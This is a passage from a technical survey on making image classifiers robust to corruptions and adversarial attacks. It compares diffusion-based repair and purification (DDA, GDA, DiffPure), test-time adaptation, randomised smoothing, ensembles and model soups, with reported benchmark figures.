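| Both, averaged (DDA) (%) | 29.7 | 40.0 | 44.2 | 44.5 | 49.4 |

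The repair itself brings most of the gain for the weak ResNet-50. It brings little or nothing for the stronger networks, and the two base-size networks classify the repaired images less accurately than the corrupted ones. DDA still gains four to seven points on these networks because they misclassify the corrupted and repaired versions of an image under different corruptions.

The repair works on most high-frequency damage, such as Gaussian noise, impulse noise and JPEG compression. It fails on fog, frost and brightness changes, and without the fallback, accuracy drops sharply under fog and contrast changes. The arithmetic above explains part of this, since noising does not hide broad haze and the guidance then preserves it as part of the coarse structure. Gao and colleagues add that ImageNet itself may contain hazy pictures, in which case the diffusion model has learned haze as a normal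 image feature.

On a second benchmark, with ten corruptions chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C, DDA raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 25.8% to 29.4% but lowered Swin-T's from 44.2% to 43.8% and ConvNeXt-T's from 47.2% to 46.3%. DDA did better on watermarked images, raising the ResNet-50's accuracy from 47.4% to 58.3%. DiffPure, which uses the same diffusion model without guidance to purify attacked images, lowered the accuracy of every network in the table on ImageNet-C.

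### Guiding the repair with the classifier

DDA's guidance only compares images, so it doesn't measure whether a repair helps the classifier. *GDA* (Generalized Diffusion Adaptation; Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces this guidance with three losses that steer each reverse diffusion step.

- The marginal entropy loss measures how uncertain the classifier is about several augmented copies of the current estimate. It averages their class probabilities into $\bar p$ and computes $-\sum_k \bar p(k)\log\bar p(k)$. If two copies both give "dog" 0.9 and "cat" 0.1, the loss is 0.33. If the second copy reverses those numbers, the average is 0.5 each and the loss rises to 0.69.
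- The style loss uses CLIP to pull the image towards a text description of the training images, such as "photo-realistic".
- The content loss compares patches of the estimate with patches of the original. It rewards a match between patches at the same location, which discourages the model from moving or replacing objects.

GDA then keeps either the original or the repaired image, whichever the classifier is less uncertain about. Its style loss lets it attempt changes that DDA's guidance hinders, such as making a sketch look more like a photograph. Tsai and colleagues report accuracy gains of 4.4 to 5.0 points on ImageNet-C and 2.5 to 7.4 points on renditions, sketches and artificially stylised images. They used the middle severity of ImageNet-C, so these results are not comparable with DDA's scores in the table above.

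A classifier can be confidently wrong, and guiding the repair to reduce its uncertainty may then push the image further towards the wrong class. The content loss limits this but doesn't rule it out. GDA also benefits from CLIP's training on web images, which DDA does not use.

### Changing the weights instead

Uncertainty can also guide changes to the classifier. Tent updates the network's parameters after each batch of test images to make its predictions more certain, and the changes accumulate. MEMO does this for one image at a time, using augmented copies of the image, and then resets the network. Gao and colleagues compared both methods with DDA at the highest corruption severity, adapting to each corruption type separately.

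| | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDA (%) | 29.7 | 40.0 | 44.2 | 44.5 | 49.4 |
| MEMO (%) | 24.7 | 29.5 | 37.8 | 37.0 | 45.8 |
| Tent, batches of 64, shuffled (%) | 37.8 | 50.6 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 59.1 |
| Tent, one image at a time, shuffled (%) | 11.4 | 25.6 | 35.6 | 34.5 | 45.8 |
| Tent, batches of 64, sorted by class (%) | 10.4 | 7.6 | 30.5 | 7.3 | 34.5 |

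With large, shuffled batches, Tent beats DDA by 8 to 13 points. Under the other two conditions, Tent does worse than DDA on every network, and usually worse than no adaptation. The loss is probably part of the cause. A network can become certain by giving every image the same answer, so the version of Tent in this comparison adds a term that spreads the predictions evenly over the classes. That term is sensible for a shuffled batch, but if all 64 images show dogs, it pushes some of the answers away from "dog".

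When all 15 corruptions were mixed in shuffled batches of 64, Tent's accuracy fell to 6.5% with the ResNet-50 but still reached 47.4% with ConvNeXt-T, three points above DDA. The best choice therefore depends on how images arrive. A fixed camera may record the same few objects for hours, which resembles the sorted case, while a service that processes photographs from many users gets something closer to shuffled batches. DDA processes each image separately, so order and batch size don't affect it.

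### Run time

This independence makes DDA slow, because it must repeat the whole diffusion process for every image. On a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card with a ResNet-50, Gao and colleagues measured 13.5 seconds per image for DDA, 31.7 for DiffPure and 0.7 for MEMO. At DDA's speed, the 50,000 images of a single ImageNet-C corruption at one severity take almost eight days on one card. A faster sampling method cut DDA's time to 2.4 seconds, which is still much too slow for live video, and lowered its accuracy from 29.7% to 27.0%. GDA also skips some reverse steps to save time, but it has to compute three losses at each remaining step.

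Conventional restorers need only one pass through a network, but the computation this takes varies widely. In the haze experiments, ConvIR gave better detection scores than SFNet while using 42 billion arithmetic operations per image, compared with SFNet's 775 billion. For face recognition, the gate avoids most of the computation by skipping restoration for about 70% of the videos.

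## Does diffusion denoising stop deliberate attacks?

Diffusion models can also purify attacked images, if denoising removes the adversarial perturbation along with the added noise. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method of this kind, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. DiffPure works with an existing classifier and requires no assumptions about the attack.

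### The wash-out argument

Let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the distributions of clean and attacked images after noising to step $t$. Nie and colleagues prove that the difference between them never grows as the noise increases:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\,\mathrm{KL}[p_t\,\|\,q_t]\le 0 .$$

With enough noise, clean and attacked images become nearly indistinguishable, so the reverse process should turn both into similar clean images. But too much noise also hides the object, so against max-norm attacks DiffPure runs only the first 10% of the noise-adding forward process on CIFAR-10 and the first 15% on ImageNet.

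At a diffusion time of 0.1, the retained signal fraction is about 0.90, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. That is more than five times the size of a max-norm perturbation of 8/255, which is about 0.06 on the same scale. But the theorem doesn't establish how close the two distributions are by then. In an equal-weights linear model like the earlier one, the perturbation would still shift a CIFAR-10 image's score about ten times as much as this noise typically does.

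A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean original by the size of the perturbation plus terms that grow with the amount of noise. This limits the damage purification can do, but because the bound is never smaller than the perturbation, it can't show that purification removes any of the perturbation.

In the first results, DiffPure outperformed adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with a max-norm radius of 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported 89.0% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 65.2% robust accuracy for the best network of the same architecture adversarially trained without extra data. DiffPure also seemed to resist different kinds of attack. In a separate ResNet-50 test, it scored 70.0% against a max-norm attack, 70.9% against a Euclidean attack of radius 1, and 55.0% against an attack that slightly moves pixels.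 A network adversarially trained against the max-norm attack scored 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8% on the same three attacks.

Nie and colleagues name two limits of DiffPure. Its run time grows with the amount of noise it adds, which rules out real-time use. Diffusion models are also sensitive to colour, so DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions.

### Why the defence is hard to test

Measured robust accuracy depends on how well the evaluator searches for harmful changes. To guide the search, the evaluator must calculate how the loss responds to each pixel, but an image may pass through the denoising network 100 times before it reaches the classifier. Tracing the calculation back through every pass can take more memory than a graphics card has. Some evaluators therefore left the denoising network out of the calculation or approximated it. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method,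 which reconstructs the intermediate images in reverse order instead of storing them. This method is exact in theory, but in practice numerical errors can send the search in a poor direction.

Randomness also makes purification harder to evaluate. The purifier draws new noise on every run, so a change that fools the system once may fail the next time. Evaluators can average over many runs, but this finds a change that does moderate harm on most of them, which may be far less harmful than the worst change for the run being scored.

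*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found a flaw in AutoAttack, the standard testing software. Its version for random defences accepted an altered image as a success after one wrong answer, even if the next run classified the image correctly. Fixing this lowered DiffPure's score in the paper's tests from 62.1% to 56.3%.

### What stronger tests found

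Two groups repeated the evaluation with more accurate calculations of how the loss changes with the image. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a shortened denoising chain for the calculation, while Liu and colleagues used the full chain. They also tested GDMP, a purifier that steers the reverse process to keep the result similar to the input. All figures below are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a max-norm radius of 8/255.

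| Evaluation | DiffPure (%) | GDMP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 70.64 | 90.10 |
| Liu and colleagues | 55.96 | 40.97 |
| Liu and colleagues, longer search | 48.93 | – |
| Lee and Kim | 46.84 | 24.06 |

Most of the disagreement about DiffPure comes from differences in the length of the search. Lee and Kim used ten times as many search steps as Liu and colleagues did in their main test. When Liu and colleagues matched that number, their result came within about two points of Lee and Kim's. Sampling error in tests of 512 and 1,024 images is far too small to explain a drop of more than 20 points.

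GDMP's steering may also preserve the perturbation. In Lee and Kim's tests, removing the steering raised robust accuracy from 24.1% to 38.4%, while steering by a measure of visual similarity lowered it to 6.9%. Liu and colleagues found much smaller differences between the same three versions, with robust accuracy ranging from 38.2% to 41.0%.

The overestimate was much smaller for Euclidean attacks. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 75.8%, compared with the 78.6% originally reported.

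Lee and Kim also compared purification with adversarial training under the same threats. Their improved purifier adds and removes noise eight times, with less noise in the early rounds, and combines ten such runs. Where they used two attacks, the table gives each defence's lower score. The adversarial training column shows their best result for the same classifier architecture as the purifiers in that row. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

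| Robust accuracy | Adversarial training (%) | DiffPure (%) | Improved purifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 63.4 | 46.8 | 55.8 |
| SVHN, max norm 8/255 | 60.9 | 34.3 | 49.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 78.8 | 79.5 | 83.6 |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 39.1 | 38.7 | 42.2 |

Adversarial training is clearly better than purification against max-norm attacks on small images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 75.3% accuracy under attack, which is higher than DiffPure originally claimed, though the networks differ. Purification does better against Euclidean attacks, at least with the improved purifier.

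Purification's lead on ImageNet is doubtful because Lee and Kim used a shorter attack search there to save computation. When Liu and colleagues lengthened the search against an ImageNet purifier, the purifier's robust accuracy fell from 46.9% to 35.3%. Purification is still more accurate on clean ImageNet images, with 70.7% for the improved purifier and 63.9% for the adversarially trained network.

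### Randomness and compression

Nie and colleagues had already found evidence that the defence's robustness depends on randomness. When they removed the random noise from the reverse process, robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, although clean accuracy rose slightly.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured how much randomness contributes by fixing the noise. The attacker searches with exactly the same noise that the purifier will use in the test.

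| Robust accuracy | Noise unknown (%) | Noise unknown, attack averaged over runs (%) | Noise known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 71.9 | 59.3 | 23.7 |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 63.7 | 59.0 | 29.5 |

About two thirds of the apparent robustness on CIFAR-10 therefore came from the attacker not knowing the noise. The rest is a real gain, since an unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier scored 0% in tests by Liu and colleagues. The ImageNet figures rely on approximate calculations, so even 29.5% may be too high.

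Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a smaller diffusion model. Robust accuracy was 47.3% when the attacker knew none of the noise, 45.4% when the attacker knew only the forward noise, 35.3% with only the reverse noise, and 16.8% with both. According to the wash-out argument, the robustness comes from the forward noise, but revealing only that noise lowered accuracy by just 1.9 points.

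Purification doesn't bring the attacked image closer to the original either. On CIFAR-10, Liu and Wei found that the average Euclidean distance from the clean image rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. They attribute the real gain to compression. With the noise fixed, the purifier $f$ sends similar images to almost the same output, even though that output is some distance from the original. For a change $\eta$ to the clean image $x$, the compression rate is

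$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|}{\|\eta\|}.$$

A rate of 0.23 means that a change of length 1 in the input becomes a change of length 0.23 in the output, so the attack that reaches the classifier is much smaller. The reverse process causes most of this reduction. It shrinks changes that make a picture unlike natural images and largely preserves changes that match how natural images differ from one another.

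When the attacker knew the noise, robust accuracy was higher with stronger compression, meaning a lower compression rate. With very little noise, the rate was 0.55 and robust accuracy was 0.1%. At DiffPure's usual noise level they were 0.23 and 23.7%, and at a higher level they were 0.20 and 35.3%. Liu and Wei also predicted robust accuracy from the compression rate and the size of attack the classifier could withstand without a purifier. They predicted 26.0% for the usual setting, close to the measured 23.7%. For a version without forward noise, they predicted 40.9%, but it scored 34.9%. One likely reason for the overestimates is that they measured compression on random changes, while an attacker can look for changes that shrink less.

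Whether randomness should count as protection depends on the attacker. An attacker who knows the random seed, the number from which software generates its noise, faces the fixed-noise case. If the noise stays secret, it is a real obstacle. Liu and colleagues found that one image change designed to work against 128 known noise patterns at once raised the loss much less than a change designed for a single pattern. But the purifier draws new noise each time, so an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly may eventually get noise that lets the attack succeed.

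Training can make the purifier itself more resistant to attack. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations reshaped to resemble Gaussian noise. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 48.9% to 55.8% under the longer search, and robust accuracy also rose when the attacker knew the noise. On ImageNet, the gain under the longer search was only half a percentage point.

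### Purifiers that do not use diffusion

Other purifiers may need only one pass through a network and no random noise, which makes them faster and easier to test. Liu and Wei's results are another reason to consider them. If the lasting protection comes from strong compression around an image that the classifier still gets right, a purifier designed for compression could provide that protection without a diffusion model.

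However, existing alternatives have done badly under direct attack. DISCO predicts each pixel's clean colour from local image features. On CIFAR-10, at a max-norm radius of 8/255, it scored 47.2% when Lee and Kim used an approximate attack and 0% when they computed gradients through the whole defence. SODEF, which is meant to make a classifier's features settle at stable points, scored 57.8% when gradients were computed with the adjoint method but 49.3% when they were computed directly. The underlying classifier scored 53.7% without SODEF, so adding it made the system less robust.

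### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of weak searches because it comes with a proof. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so denoised smoothing puts a denoiser $D$ before the classifier $f$:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big[f(D(x+\delta))=c\big],\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

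Let $p_a$ be the share of votes for the winning class and $p_b$ the share for the runner-up, over all possible noise. As Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, set out, the winner cannot change within the Euclidean radius

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_a)-\Phi^{-1}(p_b)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve.

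The proof works because moving the image by a distance $r$ moves the cloud of noisy copies by $r$, and the old and new clouds still overlap. In the worst case, the winner's share falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_a)-r/\sigma)$ and the runner-up's rises to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_b)+r/\sigma)$. The radius is the distance at which the two shares are equal. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is $0.25\times(1.28+1.28)=0.64$. More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which narrows the winner's lead.

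The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. It covers only changes within the Euclidean radius, which a rotation or thick fog can easily exceed. It is also weak against max-norm attacks, which can alter every pixel. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a certified Euclidean radius of 0.64 protects against max-norm changes of only about 3/255 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.4/255 on a 224 by 224 pixel image.

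Developers can't calculate the vote shares exactly for a large network, so they estimate them by running each of a limited number of noisy copies through the denoiser and classifier. The certificate therefore holds only with a chosen level of statistical confidence. DiffPure has no such guarantee because its output normally comes from a single random run.

### Mismatch between denoiser and classifier

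In diffusion-denoised smoothing, the denoiser is a ready-made diffusion model. Developers choose the step at which the model's noise level matches $\sigma$ and estimate the clean image in one pass, which saves time and prevents errors from building up over many steps. But the model's estimate of the noise, $\hat\epsilon$, differs from the true noise $\epsilon$, and the error goes into the picture:

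$$\hat x_0 = x+\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\,(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon).$$

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the denoised images differed more from the originals as the noise increased, both in Euclidean distance and in a learned measure of visual similarity. The defence therefore creates its own distribution shift, because the classifier was trained on clean images but receives denoised ones.

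This can shrink the radius, but the certificate remains valid because it holds for any classifier and denoiser. If the vote in the example above narrows from 90% against 10% to 80% against 20%, the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.42.

Their solution is to train the classifier on the denoiser's mistakes. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it to find a pattern that, after denoising, raises the classifier's loss. They then update the classifier to lower the loss on that denoised image. This resembles adversarial training, except that the search changes the added noise instead of the original image. Hedayatnia and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the handwritten digits of MNIST. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least a given size. The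 method requires retraining the classifier, which diffusion-denoised smoothing was supposed to avoid, but this takes much less compute than retraining the diffusion model.

Purification can weaken an adversarially trained classifier. Nie and colleagues reported that combining the two improved robustness, but Lee and Kim found the opposite with stronger tests. On CIFAR-10 at a max-norm radius of 8/255, purification lowered one such classifier's robust accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%, and a TRADES classifier's from 55.3% to 54.0%. Doubling the number of noising steps lowered both further, to 53.0% and 51.5%. A mismatch may also explain this result, since these classifiers learned to handle small changes to real photographs, whereas purification changes the whole image much more than the attack did.

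## When do ensembles help, and can they be trained to avoid the trade-offs?

A purifier processes the image before the classifier does, so any damage it causes is passed to the classifier. The models in an ensemble each process the original image, and averaging their predictions helps to the extent that they make different mistakes.

Suppose each of $M$ models makes a prediction with variance $\sigma^2$, and the predictions of any two models have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their sum is made up of $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $M^2$ gives the variance of the average:

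$$\frac{M\sigma^2+M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2}{M^2}=\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\Big).$$

With five models, the variance falls to 92% of a single model's at a correlation of 0.9 and to 44% at a correlation of 0.3. Adding models cannot reduce the variance below $\rho\sigma^2$, so at a correlation of 0.9 even a thousand models would remove less than a tenth of a single model's variance.

Averaging also does not reduce bias, the error that the models share. If every network has learned to treat the sea as evidence for a turtle, they will all mistake a tortoise in the water for a turtle, and so will their average. Networks trained on the same images with the same recipe probably share many such errors.

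### Deep ensembles against one larger network

A deep ensemble consists of several copies of one architecture that differ only in their random starting parameters and the order of their training images. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether such ensembles cope with shift better than a single network of similar accuracy. They trained five copies of each of 13 architectures, ten on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and averaged the predictions of four copies at a time. They compared these ensembles with 137 single CIFAR-10 models and 78 single ImageNet models.

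One study plotted each model's error on familiar images against its error on shifted ones, such as ImageNet-V2. The single models lay close to a straight line, and the ensembles lay on the same line. Separate lines fitted to the two groups had coefficients that differed by at most 1%. The ensembles therefore had no effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what accuracy on familiar images predicts.

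A single larger network can improve predictions on the same images as an ensemble does. An ensemble of four ResNet-18s and a single wider network, WideResNet-18-4, had almost equal Brier scores (the squared error of the class probabilities) on both the CIFAR-10 test set and a newly collected version of it. Abe and colleagues measured how much each improved on a single ResNet-18, image by image. The ensemble's and the wider network's improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one, about as high as between two ensembles of matching performance.

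Disagreement between ensemble members is also a weaker sign that an image is unfamiliar than researchers had assumed. Members disagree more on shifted images, but each member is also less certain about them. When Abe and colleagues compared images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, the members disagreed by nearly the same amount on familiar and shifted images.

Ensembles still improve accuracy under shift, by about as much as their better clean accuracy predicts. Abe and colleagues recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, since training a single model that matches an ensemble isn't always straightforward. The choice between an ensemble and a single model then depends mostly on the available compute.

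Ensembles whose members are deliberately chosen for different strengths might still be more robust than their clean accuracy predicts. Abe and colleagues found no such gain from mixing architectures and training methods, but they drew the members at random from models with similar clean accuracy. They did not pair, for example, a network that is good in noise with one that is good in fog.

### Averaging weights instead of outputs

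An ensemble of $k$ networks takes $k$ times as much computation for each image. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, avoid this by averaging the networks' parameters, which leaves a single network to run:

$$\theta_{\text{soup}}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i .$$

Averaging the weights of linear models gives exactly the same output as averaging their predictions. For deep networks, it can fail completely. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn computes the same function with weights 1 and 1 as with −1 and −1, but averaging the two sets gives weights of 0 and 0, so the output is always zero.

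Soups work because the averaged models all start from the same pre-trained model. Fine-tuning usually leaves them in one low-loss region of parameter space, so their average lies in that region too. At high learning rates the models can end up in different regions, in which case an ordinary ensemble does better than a soup.

A uniform soup averages every fine-tuned model. A greedy soup starts with the model that has the best accuracy on held-out images, then tries adding the others in order of accuracy and keeps each one that does not lower the soup's accuracy on those images. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet 72 times with different settings. The last column below averages accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

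| | ImageNet (%) | Five natural shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.4 | 47.8 |
| Second-best single model | 79.9 | 43.9 |
| Uniform soup | 80.0 | 51.5 |
| Greedy soup | 81.0 | 50.8 |
| Ensemble | 81.2 | 50.8 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.9 | 49.4 |

Under shift, the soups match the ensemble while using a small fraction of the compute to run. The uniform soup is slightly less accurate than the best single model on ImageNet but 3.6 points more accurate under shift. This differs from what Abe and colleagues found for standard networks. One reason may be that clean accuracy poorly predicts how these fine-tuned models perform under shift, since the best two differ by half a point on ImageNet and four points under shift.

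Both greedy methods choose models by their accuracy on ImageNet images, and both do worse under shift than the versions that use every model. The gains are also much smaller when the starting model is stronger. With ViT-G, a very large transformer, the greedy soup beat the best single model by only 0.2 points on ImageNet and 0.3 under shift.

### Soups with adversarially trained models

A model soup can combine models trained for different goals. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) started from a ViT-B adversarially trained against max-norm attacks. They fine-tuned one copy against Euclidean attacks, one against attacks limited by the sum of the absolute pixel changes, and one on ordinary images. They then combined the four sets of parameters using weights that add up to 1. Some weights could be negative,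 which moves the soup away from the corresponding model.

Changing the weights moves the network smoothly between clean accuracy and robustness to each type of attack, without further training. The resulting network is somewhat less robust than one trained against every attack at once. On CIFAR-10, a soup withstood all three attack types on 42.0% of images, compared with 47.2% for a network trained on whichever attack was most harmful.

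For natural shifts and corruptions, Croce and colleagues tried 460 combinations of weights on 1,000 labelled images from each test set. One version uses the best combination for each test set, and the other uses the single combination with the best average. In the table, the ImageNet-C column shows plain accuracy, and "conflict" images have the shape of one class and the texture of another.

| | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Conflict (%) | ImageNet-C (%) |
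|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 82.6 | 28.0 | 47.9 | 30.5 | 64.5 |
| Adversarial training | 76.9 | 12.4 | 55.8 | 59.5 | 55.4 |
| AdvProp | 83.4 | 34.8 | 53.0 | 39.0 | 70.4 |
| Ensemble of the four ingredients | 81.3 | 23.1 | 54.8 | 56.0 | 68.2 |
| One soup for all test sets | 82.5 | 34.3 | 53.8 | 38.5 | 66.8 |
| Best soup for each test set | 82.3 | 38.3 | 56.4 | 67.0 | 69.3 |

The strong result in the last row depends on labelled images from the new distribution, which the other methods don't use. The single soup also relied on labelled examples from every test set, yet it trails AdvProp on average. The results are better evidence for quick adaptation, since 100 labelled images were enough for Croce and colleagues to choose a soup that did well on other images from the same test set.

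The chosen weights also indicate which models help with each shift. The standard model dominates on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, while the max-norm model matters most for renditions, sketches and conflict images. In the best soups for conflict images, the standard model has a weight of −0.4, the lowest in the search. Croce and colleagues suggest that this negative weight reduces the soup's reliance on texture.

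### An ensemble inside one fine-tuning run

Soups still require many fine-tuning runs. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) try to get a similar benefit from a single run. They build on Mixout, which resets a random subset of the parameters to their pre-trained values at every step and trains only the rest. Each random subset defines a slightly different network, so they treat the final parameters as an average over many networks.

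By the variance formula above, this average gains little if the networks are nearly identical. If the random choice changes at every step, the networks have too little time to become different from one another. GMixout therefore works in episodes.

1. Choose a random 10% or so of the parameters to train, and hold the others at reference values. The first reference is the pre-trained model.
2. Train the chosen parameters for a fixed number of steps, such as 100.
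3. Move the reference part of the way towards the result: $\Phi_i=\lambda\Phi_{i-1}+(1-\lambda)\Delta_i$, where $\Phi$ is the reference, $\Delta_i$ the parameters at the end of the episode, and $\lambda = 0.5$.
4. Start again from the new reference with a different random choice.

If a parameter has a reference value of 2.0 and ends the episode at 3.0, its next reference value is 2.5. The moving reference lets the network adapt when the pre-trained model is a poor fit for the new task.

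The next table compares GMixout with the original CLIP model, which classifies images by matching them to text descriptions of the classes.

| | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | Average of four shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 68.2 | 62.0 | 76.4 | 46.6 | 51.6 | 59.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.7 | 73.9 | 65.0 | 47.1 | 40.0 | 56.5 |
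| Mixout | 82.7 | 72.6 | 62.7 | 45.0 | 37.4 | 54.4 |
| Soup of five models | 84.4 | 74.9 | 68.9 | 50.9 | 45.3 | 60.0 |
| Fixed random subset | 83.2 | 74.0 | 70.4 | 49.9 | 47.7 | 60.5 |
| GMixout | 82.8 | 73.6 | 71.6 | 50.4 | 47.2 | 60.7 |

GMixout beats the original CLIP model by 1.6 points on average under shift, but it loses almost five points on renditions and more than four on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. Its average gain comes mainly from ImageNet-V2, the set most like the images it trained on. GMixout still loses some of CLIP's robustness, though much less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

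The ImageNet result also offers little support for the ensemble explanation, because training one fixed random subset of the parameters, with no averaging over subsets, comes within 0.2 points of GMixout. The evidence is stronger on DomainNet, which contains photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art of the same classes. After training on sketches and testing on the other three styles, GMixout scored 75.3%, a fixed subset 72.0%, and the original CLIP 72.8%. A version that kept the moving reference but trained every parameter scored 68.3%. About half of GMixout's 7-point gain over that version therefore comes from training fewer parameters, and the rest comes from changing the subset.

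GMixout also trains more slowly than ordinary fine-tuning, even though it has few active parameters. In tests by Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, each training step took 123 milliseconds rather than 70, but needed less memory. The finished network runs at the normal speed.

### Weighting models for a changed mix of classes

Developers can adjust how much weight each model gets instead of changing the models themselves. Weights chosen for the lowest loss on a set of reference data may suit only that data. In *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026) instead look for weights whose loss grows slowly as the data moves away from the reference set.

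The developer first sets an acceptable loss $\tau$. Let $R(w,q)$ be the loss of an ensemble with weights $w$ when the classes occur in proportions $q$, and let $q_0$ be the reference proportions. The fragility of the ensemble is the smallest $\kappa$ for which

$$R(w,q)\le\tau+\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,q_0]\quad\text{for every } q .$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5, $\kappa$ is 0.2, and the reference data has two equally common classes. If only one class remains in use, the KL term is $\log 2$, or 0.69, so the loss can be at most 0.64.

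To lower the fragility, the method alternates between two steps. It first weights each class $j$ in proportion to $q_0(j)\,e^{r_j/\kappa}$, where $r_j$ is the loss on that class, so the classes on which the ensemble does badly count for more. It then adjusts the model weights to lower the loss on this harder mix. For example, with two equally common classes, losses of 0.3 and 0.7, and a $\kappa$ of 0.4, the harder class makes up 73% of the new mix.

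Cetinkaya and colleagues tested the method on four text datasets with eight language models. When only the hardest class remained in the test set, the method's accuracy on film reviews was 36.3%, compared with 32.5% for the best rival weighting method and 25.1% for equal weights. On question types, the figures were 72.0%, 69.9% and 61.7%. The ensemble beat the best single model by much less, between 0.4 and 2.8 points on average across the four datasets, and it requires running all eight models.

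The method may suit some image tasks, such as identifying animals in wildlife camera photos from a place with a different mix of species. But the bound assumes that the images within each class stay the same, so it doesn't cover fog, which changes the images. Tests on text also can't show how well the method would work on corrupted images.

### High- and low-frequency experts

Training for robustness to noise often lowers accuracy in fog, so one option is to use a different network for each. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* does this with two networks that both start from AugMix training. The high-frequency expert then trains on images with Gaussian noise and blur, and the low-frequency expert trains on images with altered contrast. The system averages their predictions.

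The high-frequency expert also has a training penalty on the total variation of its first layer's feature maps, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring values:

$$\mathrm{TV}(F)=\sum_{r,c}\Big(\big|F[r+1,c]-F[r,c]\big|+\big|F[r,c+1]-F[r,c]\big|\Big),$$

where $F[r,c]$ is the value in row $r$ and column $c$ of a feature map.

The row 9, 1, 9, 1 has a total variation of 24. Adding 2 to every value leaves it at 24, and averaging the values to 5, 5, 5, 5 reduces it to zero. The penalty therefore discourages the rapid fluctuations that noise produces, but not an even haze. Used alone, it improved the network's performance on noise and blur but worsened it on clean images, fog and contrast.

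Contrast training helped in fog, unlike the random low-frequency noise that Yin and colleagues tried. A likely reason is that changing the contrast, like fog, leaves the layout of the picture intact. This training also improved accuracy under frost, brightness changes and some kinds of noise, but reduced it under blur.

The fair comparison is with an ordinary ensemble of the same size whose members were trained with the same kinds of augmentation. This comparison used ResNet-18s on a 100-class version of ImageNet. The corruption errors here are plain averages.

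| Networks | Clean error (%) | Corruption error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One AugMix network | 11.8 | 40.9 |
| Two AugMix networks | 10.9 | 39.1 |
| Two networks, each with noise, blur and contrast training | 11.0 | 29.0 |
| High- and low-frequency experts, no penalty | 11.4 | 28.4 |
| High- and low-frequency experts, with penalty | 11.7 | 25.9 |

Specialisation alone lowers the corruption error by only 0.6 points and raises the clean error by 0.4. The extra augmentation accounts for most of the 13-point gain over two plain AugMix networks, and the penalty adds 2.5 points. There is no comparison with a pair of networks that both use the penalty, so it's unclear how much of the 2.5-point gain requires a specialist. The penalty increases clean error, but averaging with a low-frequency expert is a good way to limit the increase.

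On the full ImageNet-C with ResNet-50s, the experts had an mCE of 47.9%, compared with 51.9% for an ordinary pair trained with AugMix and DeepAugment. The difference overstates the benefit of specialisation, because the ordinary pair did not have the noise, blur and contrast training. Adding only the penalty to one member gave an mCE of 49.7%.

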